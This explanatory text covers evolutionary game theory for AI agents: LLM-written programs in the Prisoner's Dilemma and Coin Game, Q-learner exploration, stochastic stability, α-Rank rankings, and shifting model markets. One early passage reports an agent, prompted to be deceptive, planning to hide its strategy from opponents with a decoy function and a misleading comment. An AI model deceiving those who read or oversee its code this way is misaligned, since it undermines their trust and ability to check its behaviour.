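The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

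Each pair of agents went through ten "meta-rounds" in each of ten separate runs. In each meta-round, an agent saw the opponent's previous program and past results, wrote a plan, and turned it into a new Python program. That program could also read the opponent's current code during play.

All three types generally earned most when paired with cooperative agents. The other two types exploited them only moderately, and deceptive agents did not clearly outperform their opponents. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned to look one move ahead and hide this with a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program looked ahead but contained neither the decoy nor the comment. The programming instructions had forbidden comments.

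Under the replicator equation, every mixed population in the Coin Game moved towards one made up only of payoff-maximising agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. The paper suggests that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because Tit-for-Tat is easy to program, whereas cooperation on the Coin Game's grid is not.

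In the stable deceptive population, two agents with deceptive prompts may still mostly cooperate, since programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler over the ten meta-rounds as agents settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat.

The cooperative population is also stable only against the two other objectives. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs came from 50-round matches, and the standard prompt told agents the match length. Two Tit-for-Tat programs earn 150 each in such a match, but a program that plays Tit-for-Tat for 49 rounds and then defects earns 152 against Tit-for-Tat. That program could invade unless its opponents checked its code for the instruction to defect in the last round.

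The study had no comparison group that couldn't see code, so it is unclear how much reading code contributed to these results. Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of moves.

In a smaller experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, even if their text differed. The pairs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt included advice to consider cooperating at the start and to consider Tit-for-Tat as a fallback, so the cooperation could have come from this advice. The experiment also did not test whether the programs could recognise a cheat.

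Agents must also read each other's code accurately. In the paper's test, twelve models predicted whether each of 239 human-written programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when all the names inside the code were scrambled. Newer models may do better, but programs written to mislead a reader would presumably be harder to predict. A company could also publish one program and run another, which the experiment's design ruled out.

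### Selection among learning rules

Rules for learning can compete, as well as rules for playing a game. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) studied selection on the temperature of Q-learners, which sets how much they explore. The learners play a public goods game in which contributing costs 1 and everyone in the group gets the same reward, which depends on how many contribute.

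In Mintz and Fu's mathematical model, one learner with a new temperature joins a group whose other members all have the old one. Everyone starts by contributing half the time and follows the Q-learning equation, with its entropy term, until their behaviour settles. The new temperature spreads if the newcomer earns more than a member of a group without newcomers. Mintz and Fu then repeat the calculation with a slightly higher temperature until the newcomer no longer has an advantage.

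They found that the reward function determines whether exploration evolves upwards, downwards or towards an intermediate value. In groups of three with a high enough reward for full contribution, selection favoured more exploration once the reward for two contributors passed a threshold. They had found earlier, in *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2023), that exploration often evolves downwards in two-player, two-action games.

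An example based on the model shows why a learner can benefit from exploring more. Suppose each of three learners receives 5 if one contributes, 9.5 if two do and 10 if all three do. The third contribution gives each learner only 0.5 more but takes 1 from the contributor, so a learner does best by being the only one who doesn't contribute.

| Group | How often members contribute | Average payoff |
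|---|---|---|
| All three at temperature 0.05 | 92% | 8.9 |
| One newcomer at 0.5, two others at 0.05 | Newcomer 27%, others almost 100% | Newcomer 9.4, others 8.6 |
| All three at temperature 0.5 | 83% | 8.6 |

The newcomer's higher temperature makes it respond less strongly to its rewards, so it contributes less at the start, and the other two learn to make up the difference. Unlike a LOLA learner, it gains this advantage without anticipating how the others will learn. But once all three have the higher temperature, nobody makes up the difference, and they all earn less than the original group did.

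When a company keeps whichever settings of its pricing program earned the most, it is selecting learning rules. Its results depend on how the competing programs learn, so a setting that did well last year may do badly once competitors adopt it.

The model greatly simplifies learning. It replaces individual rewards with averages and assumes that learners with equal temperatures behave alike. But in Mintz and Fu's own simulations, such learners often diverge after different early experiences. The learners also have no memory of previous rounds, so they cannot reciprocate.

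### Stochastic stability

If no strategy can resist invasion forever, a researcher can ask how much time the population spends with each one. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends there stays above zero as mutations become extremely rare.

With the strategies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote under the Prose prompt, for example, cooperative agents in a large population earned more than aggressive ones once they made up about 28% of the total. Suppose there are 100 agents, and selection always moves them towards the strategy that earns more. Leaving the aggressive state then takes about 28 mutations at nearly the same time, while leaving the cooperative state takes about 72. As mutations become rarer, leaving the cooperative state becomes vastly less likely than leaving the aggressive one, so only the cooperative state is stochastically stable, although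 both are evolutionarily stable.

The predicted outcome may take far too long to arrive to matter. If each agent has a 1% chance of mutating in a round, the chance that 28 of the 100 mutate in the same round is less than one in 10³⁰. The prediction can also change with the assumptions about complexity. Volij shows that when players prefer simpler programs and complexity is limited, unconditional defection is the only stochastically stable strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

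### How α-Rank handles cycles

In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) used long-run shares to rank AI agents. They wanted to compare systems such as versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. They argue that Nash equilibria are a poor basis for such a ranking because they are hard to compute, a game can have several, and evolving populations may never reach one.

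"α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" replaces the single equilibrium with a Markov-Conley chain, a set of states that a population never leaves once it has entered, and in which it can get from any state to any other. A chain can be a single state or a cycle through many. The method has five steps.

1. Play the agents against each other and record the average payoff for every combination of agents.
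2. Give each player's position in the game its own population, in which every member uses the same agent.
3. Let one member of one population switch to a different agent, and calculate the chance that the newcomer takes over.
4. Repeat this for every possible switch, which gives the probability of moving from each combination to the next.
5. Calculate how much time the process spends at each combination in the long run, and rank the agents by their shares of that time.

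The third step uses a formula for the chance of takeover in a population of m members. If the newcomer earns d more than the others and copying follows the Fermi rule with intensity α, the chance is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)),

or 1/m if d is zero. The formula is this simple because members play only against other populations, so d doesn't change as the newcomer spreads. When α is very large, a better agent almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. Rock, paper and scissors then get a third of the time each, which describes the cycle better than declaring one of them the winner.

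The size of the calculation limits the method. Omidshafiei and colleagues say that computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of agents, but that number grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player can choose from ten agents, two players have 100 possible combinations and ten players have ten billion.

Large values of α also exaggerate small errors. Suppose two agents win 51% and 49% of their games against the same opponent, and each population has 50 members. The better agent gets 73% of the long-run time when α is 1 and 99.99% when α is 10. But each agent would have to play about 5,000 games before a difference of two percentage points was twice its standard error. With only a few hundred games, the wrong agent could easily come out ahead and get almost all the long-run time.

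The ranking also depends on which agents are included. Suppose a developer enters five nearly identical versions of rock alongside paper and scissors. Five kinds of newcomer can now beat a population of scissors, so it leaves that state five times as fast. In the limit of large α, the population spends 45% of its time as paper, 9% as scissors and 9% as each version of rock. Paper was tied with the others before the extra rocks were added and now leads clearly, although no agent has improved.

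### When the game itself changes

α-Rank and the ESS both assume that the list of agents and the payoffs stay the same. In a market for AI models, providers add new models, withdraw old ones and change prices and rules.

Withdrawing a model can change a population much more than a rare mutant does. In the Stag Hunt, stag hunting needs a majority to spread. Suppose 60% of users have assistants that hunt stag, and half of those assistants run on the same model. If the provider withdraws that model and moves its users to one that hunts hares, the share of stag hunters immediately drops to 30%, and selection then favours hunting hares. Stag hunting is still an ESS after the change, because the definition only requires a strategy to withstand small disturbances.

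A rule change can remove stability. For example, if an operator shortens sessions enough, unconditional defectors can invade Tit-for-Tat even without drift. A new model adds strategies, and the payoffs measured between the old models don't show how any of those models will do against the new one.

More limited claims still hold. With a 90% chance of another round and the usual payoffs, rare unconditional defectors cannot spread in a population where more than 56% of agents play Tit-for-Tat and the rest always cooperate. Anyone can check this claim because it specifies the game, the residents and their shares, and the rivals and how common they are. If any of these changes, the claim should be checked again.

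A claim of stability also needs a time limit, which depends on how fast the residents change. If one copy in 1,000 turns from Tit-for-Tat into unconditional cooperation and there are no defectors, then about once every 450 generations chance alone produces a lineage of unconditional cooperators large enough for defectors to invade. If a language model rewrites every prompt each generation and turns 5% of retaliating agents into unconditional cooperators each time, defectors can invade after 12 generations. A claim that the population will resist defectors for the next 20 generations would therefore be reasonable only in the first case.

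García and van Veelen give an algorithm that finds the best possible reply to any program with a finite number of internal states, so a researcher can test such a program against every possible rival, not just a list of them. The algorithm guesses how much an opponent can earn from each state, then repeatedly improves the guess by choosing the better of cooperating and defecting. Against Tit-for-Tat, cooperating throughout earns 30, while defecting once and then making up for it earns 29.3. No reply earns more than 30, so no single rival can do better than Tit-for-Tat agents do with each other.

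The algorithm doesn't detect indirect invasions, since these need a second rival. Researchers therefore also have to test rivals in combination, letting harmless ones become common before adding a dangerous one. Twenty candidate rivals make 190 pairs, which is manageable for short programs but expensive for language models that choose every move. A newly released model adds 20 more pairs, plus the test of that model alone.
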